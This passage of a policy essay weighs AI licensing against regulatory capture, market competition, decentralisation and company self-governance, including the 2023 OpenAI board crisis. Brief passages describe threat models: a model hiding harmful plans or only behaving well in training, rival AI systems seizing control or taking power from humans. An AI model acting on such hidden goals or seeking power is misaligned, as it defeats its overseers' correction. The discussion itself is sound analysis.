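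American agencies must invite public comments before they make most rules, and a company could in theory flood an agency with technical material that nobody else can check. To look for this, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. They kept the 2,664 that were substantial enough to analyse and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

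The results did not fit the flooding theory. Comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of equal length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. More than half of the 779 commenters whose self-citation the researchers tracked cited their own work, but 38 of them accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses and nine universities.

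Citations are an imperfect measure of the advantage that critics worry about. A frontier developer's most valuable information may be unpublished test results, which it can describe in a comment or a meeting without citing anything. The researchers also left out extra attachments, such as appended reports, where a company might put long technical material. They could not tell whether any comment changed a rule, partly because many of the proposals never led to one. Earlier work on federal rules in general, which Tran and colleagues review, found that businesses and other well-resourced commenters have disproportionate influence on final rules. The study therefore weakens one account of how capture happens, but leaves the influence of lobbying, private meetings and testimony to Congress largely untested.

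### Testing the premises

Stigler's data support a more favourable view of regulation than his conclusion does. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where trucks threatened railways less, and where the roads were better. Road quality, which reflects the public's interest in protecting its roads, mattered along with the other two factors for four-wheel trucks. In another example, the government gave the smallest oil refiners import quotas worth 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. This example weakens the claim that AI rules will always favour the largest companies. AI rules might still favour them, since a safety report costs a large company about as much as a small one.

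Organised groups also lose sometimes. In ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), a collection of essays, the economist Sam Peltzman recalls working on a plan to free trucks and railways from price controls in 1971. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, killed it, explaining that most members of Congress had truckers and a union branch in their districts. As president a few years later, Ford made the same reform a top priority, and it became law by about 1980. The status quo had become too expensive, with high inflation and a bankrupt railway that Congress had to pay for. A frightening AI incident might overcome the industry's influence in a similar way, though it could also produce a hasty law.

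Peltzman says that industries often, perhaps usually, resist new regulation but play a prominent part in running it once it exists. OpenAI, Google and Meta likewise opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but by September 2026 OpenAI's head was among those asking for federal oversight. The opposition counts against the idea that the industry is simply seeking a regulator it can control. The later requests could be sincere, or an attempt to shape rules that the companies now expect anyway.

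The political scientist Daniel Carpenter objects to a habit he traces to Stigler, in which critics conclude that if a rule benefits large old firms, those firms must have designed it. Carpenter showed mathematically that a neutral regulator can produce the same pattern, because it has more data about established companies and so less reason to doubt their products. An honest AI office might approve a large developer's tenth model faster than a start-up's first because it had tested the other nine. The start-up would suffer as much as if the office were captured, but firing the officials or banning them from industry jobs would not help it.

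Agencies can expand even when their original work shrinks. The economist Andrei Shleifer notes that fires in the United States fell by 43 percent between 1987 and 2017 while the number of firefighters rose by 54 percent, as firefighters began responding to medical emergencies alongside ambulances. In the United Kingdom, both fires and the number of firefighters fell, so politics can resist this tendency. Ball notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the federal agency that enforces export controls on AI chips, has bipartisan support, yet Congress has not given it enough money to do its job properly. He uses this to argue that an AI regulator would be underfunded, which is hard to reconcile with his story of the office that keeps growing.

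Fear of blame should make officials too strict and capture should make them too lenient, so a critic who relies on both has to explain which effect will be stronger in a given case. One answer is that officials will be strict about small, visible harms, such as an offensive chatbot, and lenient about rare disasters that have never happened. If so, that is bad news for people worried about catastrophe, and it fits the story about the tattooed faces.

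### Weak capture and strong capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), distinguish two degrees of capture. Under strong capture, the industry's influence does so much damage that the public would be better off without the regulation, or with an entirely new agency. Under weak capture, the influence makes regulation less useful, but the public still benefits from it. The two are easy to confuse because a captured rule can look equally bad in either case. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was meant to make banks safer but whose costly rules led many smaller banks to close. The closures are bad for competition, but they don't show that the banking system became more dangerous.

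Whether Daniel should support the licensing bill depends partly on how strong he expects capture to be. His opposition assumed that a failed office would raise a 10 percent risk to 13 percent, which is strong capture. If the companies' influence is instead weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense, the office might still lower the risk to 9 percent even when it fails. With his one-in-five chance of success, where the risk falls to 5 percent, he should then expect an overall risk of 8.2 percent and support the bill. If he thinks half of the failures would be weak capture and half strong, the overall risk is 9.8 percent and he should still narrowly support it. He should oppose it only if he thinks more than about 56 percent of failures would be strong capture. These figures are as illustrative as the earlier ones, but they show that he could expect the office to be captured and still have reason to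 support the bill.

Distinguishing the two kinds of capture requires comparing a regulation's effects with what would have happened without it, not just showing that companies influence regulators. Nobody has made that comparison for AI.

The bootleggers and Baptists story also leaves open whether a rule benefits the public. ProMarket's collection mentions that Hewlett-Packard pushed for stricter environmental controls to raise its rivals' costs. If the controls reduced pollution, the public still benefited. Similarly, if an AI company supports a testing rule because small rivals cannot afford to comply, the rule may still catch dangerous models.

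### Capturing the absence of rules

Companies can also use their influence to prevent or weaken regulation. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and Carpenter says it is hard to prove because a researcher must first establish what the public interest required. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mainly feared this kind of capture. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, describes how companies can use safety practices such as evaluations and alignment techniques to steer officials towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues see the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

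Olson's logic also applies to legislatures. If five companies can outmanoeuvre the public inside an agency, they can probably do the same in the legislature that decides whether to create it. Someone who predicts capture in the agency but treats the lack of regulation as the public's free choice is committing the nirvana fallacy by judging the agency against an idealised Congress. One of Ball's readers raised a related objection, arguing that after a scandal, politicians without an agency to turn to would write new laws in a panic, and that these would probably be broader and subject to all the same pressures. A minimal rule now might prevent that.

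Supporters of a pause can instead reply that simple rules are harder to capture. A licensing office makes thousands of technical judgements in private, and a company can influence each one. A ban on training models above a certain size leaves much less to judgement, and journalists or rival firms could notice a breach. This reply has some force, since the companies' advantage in expertise matters most where rules are complicated.

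Truck weight limits were simple too, but the railways still got Texas and Louisiana to set one limit for trucks that competed with them and another for trucks that did not. A pause would need a definition of a more capable model, and probably exemptions for research or defence, and companies would lobby over each. The pause would also stop newcomers from overtaking the current leaders, which is the kind of protection Stigler expected industries to seek. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, companies could spend the whole pause lobbying over the complicated rules that are to replace it.

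## Trust in market competition and decentralisation as a source of safety

Even if regulators are expected to fail, companies might do worse without a rule, so many opponents of regulation also argue that competition, or the wide spread of the technology, makes AI safer. They often blend four claims: that customers punish unsafe products, that rival AI systems keep one another in check, that wide access lets defenders keep pace with attackers, and that concentrated control is itself the main danger.

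The claims affect different numbers in the model of Ruth and Daniel's dispute. If customers or rival systems restrain companies, p, the risk without the rule, is low. If defenders need wide access, a rule that restricts access removes less of the risk, even when it works. If concentrated control is the main danger, h, the failure harm, is large and grows with the power of the technology.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen combined several of these claims in *Why AI will save the world* (2023). He wanted big AI companies to build "as fast and aggressively as they can", but without the protection of a government-backed cartel. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* adds that he wanted start-ups and open-source developers to compete with them freely. He also wanted governments to work with companies to use AI for defence in each area of risk, and he ranked Chinese dominance above every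 other danger. Andreessen admires the big companies but expects them to seek a cartel if they can, so he trusts the competition between them.

### What customers can punish

An assistant that ignores instructions is a bad product, so a company has a commercial reason to make its models do what people want. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), an essay for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI researcher Nora Belrose noted that training on human feedback had turned unruly language models into helpful assistants. She added that such advances in alignment usually make models more capable too. One commenter on her essay wrote that "murderbots are not efficient translators". If this is right, companies competing for customers will do much of the safety work without being required to.

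The argument that competition makes AI safer is strongest for harms that fall on the customer, since a hospital will drop a model that invents drug doses. It is much weaker for harms to other people. Suppose a million people subscribe to an AI biology assistant, and each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that one of them uses it to start an epidemic costing the world $1 trillion. The average harm is $100 million a year, or $100 per subscriber. A safer version that cost $10 more would be well worth it for the world. But an honest subscriber who pays the extra $10 protects nobody, because the person planning the epidemic will buy the cheaper version.

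Market competition can fail to make a product safe when the product harms people other than its buyers. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) quotes three technology policy experts on one such case, the history of leaded petrol. Lead stopped engines from knocking, drivers were satisfied, and sellers earned enormous profits. Less harmful solutions arrived only after legislators changed the incentives. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and a leading opponent of licensing, tells the story to warn that a bad policy becomes hard to remove once somebody profits from it, but it illustrates the problem of harm to non-buyers at least as well.

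Even customers who care about strangers may not know which company to avoid. A developer whose models carry a 1 percent chance of disaster each year has about a 90 percent chance of avoiding one for ten years. Until a disaster happens, its record looks the same as a perfectly safe rival's, even though the rival has spent more and may have lost business. Reputation depends on accidents that people survive and hear about. An insurer might price the risk in advance, but it would have no past AI catastrophes to work from.

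In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, suggests making users liable for the harm they cause with AI, so that they look for products that won't expose them to lawsuits. He concedes that some users are anonymous or too poor to pay for a catastrophe, and would therefore extend liability to companies that offer or build the models. Customers would still choose which products to use, but the proposal relies on courts to give them a reason to avoid harming third parties.

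### Rival systems and the race between their makers

A single dominant AI system would have no equal to catch its mistakes or resist it. If many systems of similar ability compete, one company's model can find flaws in another's, and a system that tried to seize control would face opponents nearly as capable as it is.

Belrose's case against a pause depends on progress being gradual in this way. When each system is only modestly better than the last, developers can use older, well-tested systems to help align the new one. If one system leaps ahead, it may be smarter than its makers and all their trusted AIs together, and nobody will be able to correct it. She thinks nearly all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from such leaps, and that a pause would make them more likely because most proposals would stop the training of larger models but not the improvement of chips. Chip performance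 per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times the computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times after twenty years. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, capabilities could jump. She also expects a pause to push research underground or to countries with looser rules.

Lifting the pause slowly would reduce the jump, though Belrose doubts that politicians would manage it. Even then, she thinks the hardware that companies could legally use for training would improve faster than it would have without a pause. She also warned that a pause would limit safety researchers to models no better than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. That objection is weaker now, because a pause today would leave them far more capable models to study.

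Gradual progress also helps only with failures that developers can see. Belrose argued that gradient descent, the standard training method, would almost surely remove a secret plan to harm people, because it adjusts every part of the network and such a plan does not improve the model's answers. A commenter replied that training rewards planning and gathering knowledge. A good planner might conclude that power is useful, and researchers could not yet tell a model with good values from one that merely behaves well in the situations it was trained on. If the commenter is right, rival systems may all share a hidden fault that competition between them will not reveal.

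The best-known objection to relying on competition for safety is that a race makes each competitor less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

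Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s·e to the team, so its gain is ε·s·e/μ. The cost comes from the cases in which the team would have won anyway, which happen 1/n of the time. In those cases it now has a slightly higher chance of disaster, so it loses ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

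s = μ/(e·n)

If the right-hand side is 1 or more, the teams take full precautions. Safety falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises with μ, because a larger μ makes skill matter more relative to risk-taking. The table uses μ = 1, which means that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible skill to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk of disaster if everyone knows every team's capability |
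|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In the last column, everyone knows every team's capability, so the leader needs only to stay ahead of the second team and sets its safety at the gap between them divided by e. The smaller the gap, the less careful the leader is. This is a problem for the idea that rivals check one another, because they must be close in ability to do so, and that closeness makes the leader cut corners. Developers who publish their models' test scores are nearer to this case than to the one where nobody knows any team's capability.

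One result from the model supports market optimists. If each team knows only its own capability and μ is large, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues consider this a special situation, and they generally recommend that teams merge, share technology and build trust. Trust affects the model through enmity (e), because a team that expects its rivals to use powerful AI well has little reason to race them.

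An optimist can also object that the model leaves out most of what makes markets work, since it has no customers, no small accidents to learn from, and a race that ends once one team wins. These objections are fair if AI develops as other products have, with several firms selling similar systems for decades, but weaker if the first company to reach some level of capability gains a decisive advantage. So whether someone expects competition to make AI safer depends partly on their beliefs about the technology, not only on their trust in markets.

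### Whether defenders keep pace

Howard's essay responds to a 2023 proposal for standards and possibly licences for frontier models. He argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, cannot be made incapable of harm. To guarantee safety, a regulator would have to deny the public access to the full model and allow only a restricted service such as a chatbot. People seeking power would still want the full model. Criminals could steal it through bribery or blackmail, and governments and large companies could train their own for roughly $100 million, the cost of a leading model at the time. Restrictions would therefore hinder society's potential defenders more than its potential attackers.

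He would rather give everyone the full models, because he thinks most people will use them to create and protect. His main precedent is cybersecurity, where open-source software runs much of the internet and outside experts can examine it for flaws. He also argues that AI can identify the equipment that needs protecting, because any model that can exploit a weak point must be able to recognise it.

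Finding a weakness is easier than fixing it. Suppose an open model helps defenders find 1,000 flaws in the software that hospitals use, and they repair 95 percent of them within a month. Attackers with the same model could still exploit the other 50. Howard concedes that if a benchtop DNA printer could make a dangerous pathogen, securing every such machine would be a big job, but he says it would be smaller and less intrusive than restricting the world's computers. Restricting only a few large developers would also be less intrusive than restricting the world's computers, but whether it would be enough depends on how soon others can train equally capable models.

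In 2023 Buterin proposed defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, while avoiding any that give more power to a central authority. He doesn't assume that defenders will keep pace if everybody has more technology, and he criticises people who want decentralised AI but neglect defence. Where attack is easier than defence, he expects repeated catastrophes, or a strongman who offers protection and then keeps power. Rival AI systems might also check one another without protecting humans, who could lose power to AI systems as a group.

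Buterin illustrates the decentralised alternative with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Pocket air testers receive an update to detect the new virus, and open-source instructions let any modern hospital make a vaccine within weeks. Filters have already cleaned much of the indoor air. About 60 percent of people wear masks when the tester beeps and stay home if they test positive, which is enough to make the disease die out in two months. This response doesn't require trust in a health ministry's judgement, but someone still has to pay for the filters and the free vaccine designs. Buterin admits that avoiding central control undermines many ordinary business models, and he has worked on new ways to fund these public goods. Unlike Andreessen, who expects competition to supply safety, he expects it to leave much of the defensive work undone.

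The objection Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety advocates, who argued that there is no time to build all these defences if AI as capable as people is three years away and superintelligence three years after that. Howard, writing in 2023, thought there was time, and cited an estimate that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1 percent. Buterin instead asked what he would support if the timelines were that short. He would start with liability, and extend it even to owners of equipment that an AI hacks, to give them a reason to secure it.

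If liability were not enough, Vitalik Buterin would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer ones, would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would authorise either every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own army.

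The proposal is surprising from a supporter of decentralisation, but its design reflects what he distrusts. Any of the three bodies could stop the chips, but none could keep them running by itself or favour some owners over others. People would still have to trust the bodies not to stop the chips for bad reasons, and trust governments to inspect the factories. The all-or-nothing signatures are also open to Belrose's objection to pauses. When the signatures resumed, all the idle chips could restart in the same week, which could cause the sudden jump in capability that she fears.

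### When control itself is the danger

Howard worries more about what licensing would do to society if AI became extremely powerful. If it doesn't, he thinks licensing would be unnecessary and might lead to some regulatory capture, which he calls a shame but something people could live with. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, he thinks the few companies with full models could become more powerful than any state, and the board that decided who was allowed to build those models could become the most powerful group in the world.

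In this case, the harm from failure grows with the danger, so evidence that AI is more powerful than expected strengthens Howard's opposition. If a failed licensing office would double the risk of catastrophe and a successful one would halve it, the office needs more than a two-in-three chance of success to lower the risk overall, at least while the initial risk is below 50 percent. But a better office would probably not satisfy Howard. Even honest and expert officials would keep full models in a few hands, and he distrusts whoever holds that much power, so the officials' competence may not change his mind.

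Belrose takes a similar view of a worldwide pause. She thinks governments are unlikely to agree on one, and that the global institutions needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. Even if she were persuaded that a pause was achievable, the risk of tyranny would still give her a reason to oppose it.

Buterin distrusts both states and companies. Unchained, a crypto news site, quotes him criticising plans that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hoping they use it well. ForkLog, another crypto site, reports that in 2023 he was concerned that OpenAI, with about 500 staff, was serving more than 100 million people. In his 2025 essay he says militaries are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and that safety laws would exempt them by default. He also cites Covid, where research funded by several governments may have caused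 the pandemic (the origin remains disputed) and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne.

The difficulty for all three is that control may concentrate even without licensing, as Howard himself says. Companies with full access to the best models can use them to build better ones faster, and Google's many users supply it with data that improves its products and attracts more users. Quintin Pope, who also opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, called his essay "AI is centralizing by default; let's not make it worse". The R Street Institute is right that the lead has passed between five or six companies, but that is still a small number, and it could fall. Opponents who argue that licensing is dangerous because it concentrates power have to compare it with this trend, not with an open market of thousands of developers.

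Howard wants the models opened, but their owners have little commercial reason to give away their best work. A law forcing them to do so would require the state to use the kind of power over developers that he fears. He supports some regulation, including rules for high-risk uses such as medicine and a duty to disclose when AI is connected to sensitive infrastructure. He rejects rules on development on the grounds that a model cannot cause harm until someone uses it. But a new model's developers are the people most able to use it, and they can use it in their own research before anyone outside has seen it.

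By June 2026 Howard himself was objecting to that practice. In posts that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, he said that anyone who wants to slow AI's improvement of itself should stop the lab with the best model from using it for frontier research, and let everyone else use it. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite. He claimed that under this rule the frontier could not advance "by definition", but that seems wrong, because a second-placed lab could use the best model to build a better one. The rule would mainly narrow the gap between labs, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a narrow gap makes leaders less careful. Howard would rather not slow progress at all, and would open it up to as many people as possible.

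### What developers' calls for coordination imply

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for developers to coordinate on the speed of progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed. Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back, so market optimists can readily see such calls as an attempt to form a cartel. Andreessen had made a similar argument three years earlier, when he said on a podcast that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel" and rules that only firms with fleets of lawyers could follow (Fortune, 2023).

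Companies' calls for coordination can also be read as an admission that competition fails. In the racing model, when μ = 1, two bitter rivals who know nothing about anyone's capability each have a one-in-four chance of building a successful AI, compared with one in two if both took full precautions. Both would gain from an agreement, but each would do worse by slowing down alone, so a sincere company would ask for coordination too.

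The two readings predict different limits. If the companies want a cartel, the limits are likely to fall hardest on newcomers and open models, cover public releases but not the leaders' internal research, and have no end date, and prices are likely to rise. If the companies are trapped in a race, they are likely to accept limits on their own most advanced work, insist on proof that rivals are complying, and, when a competitor catches up, abandon any restraint they adopted alone. A company with a comfortable lead would probably also be more willing to slow down by itself.

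Howard criticised Anthropic for using its best model for its own research, but a would-be monopolist and a company racing out of fear would both do that. The motives could also be mixed, as with the Baptists and bootleggers. The terms of an actual agreement would be better evidence of motive. A market optimist who mainly fears a cartel should be able to support an agreement that exempts small firms, binds the leaders' internal research and expires on a fixed date, and refusing one would show that the main objection is something else.

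## Company self-governance and the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

People who expect regulators to fail, and who doubt that customers or rivals would prevent a catastrophe, may still hope that AI companies will govern themselves. A company might do this through a board with unusual powers or through a safety framework, a written policy on which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. In the model of Ruth and Daniel's dispute, effective self-governance lowers p, the risk without the licensing bill, and so weakens the case for the bill.

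### Knowledge, speed and binding structures

Most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models, as a Fortune commentary (2026) acknowledged. An engineer who sees a model behaving strangely during training can stop the run the same day, while an outside inspector would first have to learn that the run existed. Companies can also rewrite their own rules faster than legislatures can write laws. *The AI power paradox* claims that the technology's complexity and pace will make it "almost impossible" for governments to write relevant rules in reasonable time, though it says they should catch up. Rishi Sunak, who organised the first AI safety summit as British prime minister in 2023, opposed regulation two years later. He told Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, that companies such as OpenAI were working well with security researchers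 in London, who tested models the companies had volunteered.

A knowledgeable company that can act quickly may still prefer profit to caution, so defenders of self-governance also need a way to change or override its motives. Special corporate structures are meant to do this by giving the final say to people who don't profit from the company's growth.

Knowledge inside a company also does little for the public if nobody outside hears of it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, told a Senate subcommittee about the gap between discussion inside and outside the leading AI companies (Toner, 2024, *Written testimony of Helen Toner*). The Fortune commentary reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Sunak's. It says that outside groups that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, already have much of the necessary expertise, but that there is no system that requires and rewards independent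 evaluation.

### How OpenAI's structure worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computing power, and no ordinary nonprofit could raise that much, so it created a company underneath the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company and explained its main parts:

1. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.
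2. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles, came first, even if this cost them their whole financial stake.
3. Investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple of their money. The multiple for the first round was 100, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit.
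4. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

The board had eight members in 2019 and six by November 2023, so four votes could remove the chief executive. Three of the six worked for OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, who owned no equity in OpenAI, were Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. Microsoft had invested $13 billion by then but had no vote.

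OpenAI's board had a duty to the public and formal powers that would be hard to strengthen. But it could not make anyone stay. Employees held equity much like that of a start-up's staff, and they could take their skills to another company.

### The dismissal and the return

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman. In the notice from OpenAI (2023), the directors said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for them to do their job, but they gave no example. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, expecting him to remain an employee. Brockman quit the same day, and three more people then left, including the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

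Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly backed Altman, according to Fortune (2024). Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, Good Morning America reported. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated the two men. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman.

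The directors yielded four days after dismissing Altman and agreed to reinstate him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat. In messages to staff, Altman and Taylor thanked the company for its resilience. Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost any employees or customers, and that Microsoft had been ready to welcome everybody if he could not return.

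If the directors had held firm after Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff, they would have kept legal control of an organisation with almost no employees, while the same researchers built the same systems at a company that no nonprofit controlled. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have concluded that giving in was safer. The AI critic Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, takes the decision to step down as a sign that the directors had acted in good faith and wanted to keep the company alive.

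In December the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that the board's public notice accurately described its reasons. The decision to remove him did not come from worries about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted in a hurry, without warning important parties or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

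OpenAI's summary of the investigation is the most detailed official account, but it is limited as evidence. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the investigation, owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and OpenAI did not publish the full report. Still, some findings favor the old board. According to the Daily Journal, Taylor told reporters the review had concluded that the board acted in good faith.

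### What people concluded from the crisis

Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, argued that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They had joined the board cautiously hoping that OpenAI's structure could be a model for other companies. They believed that if any company could have governed itself while building advanced AI safely, it was OpenAI. Since OpenAI failed, they concluded, governments should begin building effective rules now. Lawfare also described the crisis as evidence of self-regulation's shortcomings.

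Toner and McCauley's argument against self-governance is strong if OpenAI really was the best case for it. OpenAI's written rules were unusually strict, but it also relied on a single large investor that could hire the entire staff within days. A company with several smaller backers might be less likely to lose its staff this way. To avoid the nirvana fallacy of comparing a real institution with an ideal one, Toner and McCauley would also have to show that officials would resist pressure from the same companies better than the directors did.

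Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist, which had published the original essay. They said that WilmerHale's review had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman, and that they had found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact. His openness with the new directors is weak evidence of how he treated the old ones, especially after a dismissal over candour. The point about safety is better, but it concerns whether the board was right to dismiss him, while Toner and McCauley were mainly asking whether a board can enforce its decisions. A board also needs truthful information from the chief executive to notice a safety problem.

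Others blame the directors more than the structure. The board dismissed a popular chief executive without giving staff an explanation they could evaluate, and it had not made sure that its chosen successor would support it. A board that had prepared written evidence and told Microsoft in advance might have won. This is plausible, and WilmerHale's criticism of the rushed process supports it. But a structure that protects the public only when its directors are skilled at fighting for control of a company offers less protection than its documents suggest.

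A market optimist can call the outcome a success because employees and business partners, who knew the company well and had a lot to lose, took only days to correct what they considered a hasty mistake. But they could use the same power against a correct decision. Suppose a board learned that a model could help terrorists and cancelled its release, which halved the value of the staff's shares. Employees who knew why might accept the loss, but if the board had to keep the reason secret, they would see only a falling share price and a rival offering to hire them.

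The crisis may show little. It was one case, and if WilmerHale was right about the board's reasons, nobody has yet seen a board of this kind try to stop a dangerous model against the wishes of the company's managers.

How much the crisis should change someone's view of the licensing bill depends on how much they expected from self-governance. Suppose the risk would be 10 percent if companies did nothing to restrain themselves, and self-governance would halve it if it held. A person who gives it an 80 percent chance of holding puts p at 6 percent. If the crisis lowers their estimate of that chance to 10 percent, p rises to 9.5 percent. With the earlier figures for the bill (r = 0.5 and h = 0.03), the trust they need in the licensing office to support the bill falls from 0.5 to about 0.39. Someone who gives the office a 45 percent chance of success would switch from opposing the bill to supporting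 it. Ruth and Daniel, at 60 and 20 percent, would not change sides.

### The departures and the 2025 restructuring

In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led OpenAI's work on aligning future systems, left the company. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favor of "shiny products". OpenAI then set up a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman, the chief executive, so it could hardly be an independent check on him. He later left the committee.

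In December 2024 OpenAI (2024) said its board was reviewing the corporate structure and proposed a change that would have let the business run itself as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit would have kept shares and done charitable work in fields such as health care. Critics organised as Not For Private Gain appealed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. In *An Open Letter*, they argued that removing the nonprofit's control would violate its duty to the public. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told California's attorney general that a similar petition from nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations contained "serious misconceptions". By May 2025 OpenAI had announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

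OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025, removing the profit cap and giving investors ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, emphasised that the nonprofit remained in control. Zvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* treats the removal of the profit cap as an expropriation of the nonprofit.

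Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the restructuring a substantial improvement on the first proposal, though still contrary to the charity's purpose. The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object. Directors must consider only the mission on safety and security matters, and the nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Not For Private Gain regretted that the nonprofit had lost its right to govern AGI once somebody builds it.

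The critics also doubted that the nonprofit would use its powers. Almost the same people sit on both boards, so they appoint themselves and would have to overrule themselves. The Foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which gives it a reason to prefer speed. Shareholders with two-thirds of the votes can now remove directors, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes follow the share ownership at closing, Microsoft and the other investors could do this together without the Foundation, but the other investors could not do it alone with their 47 percent.

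The events of 2023 could happen again under these rules, because staff can still leave. But halting one release is narrower than dismissing a popular chief executive and might provoke less resistance. State officials also now meet senior executives at least quarterly and can sue if the company breaks its agreements. Anyone who trusts OpenAI because its safety committee has binding powers is therefore partly trusting two state attorneys general. A libertarian who likes self-governance because it keeps the state out should like this version less.

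In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. He said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He added that joining was not an endorsement, and that outsiders should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

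### Anthropic's trust and its pledge to pause

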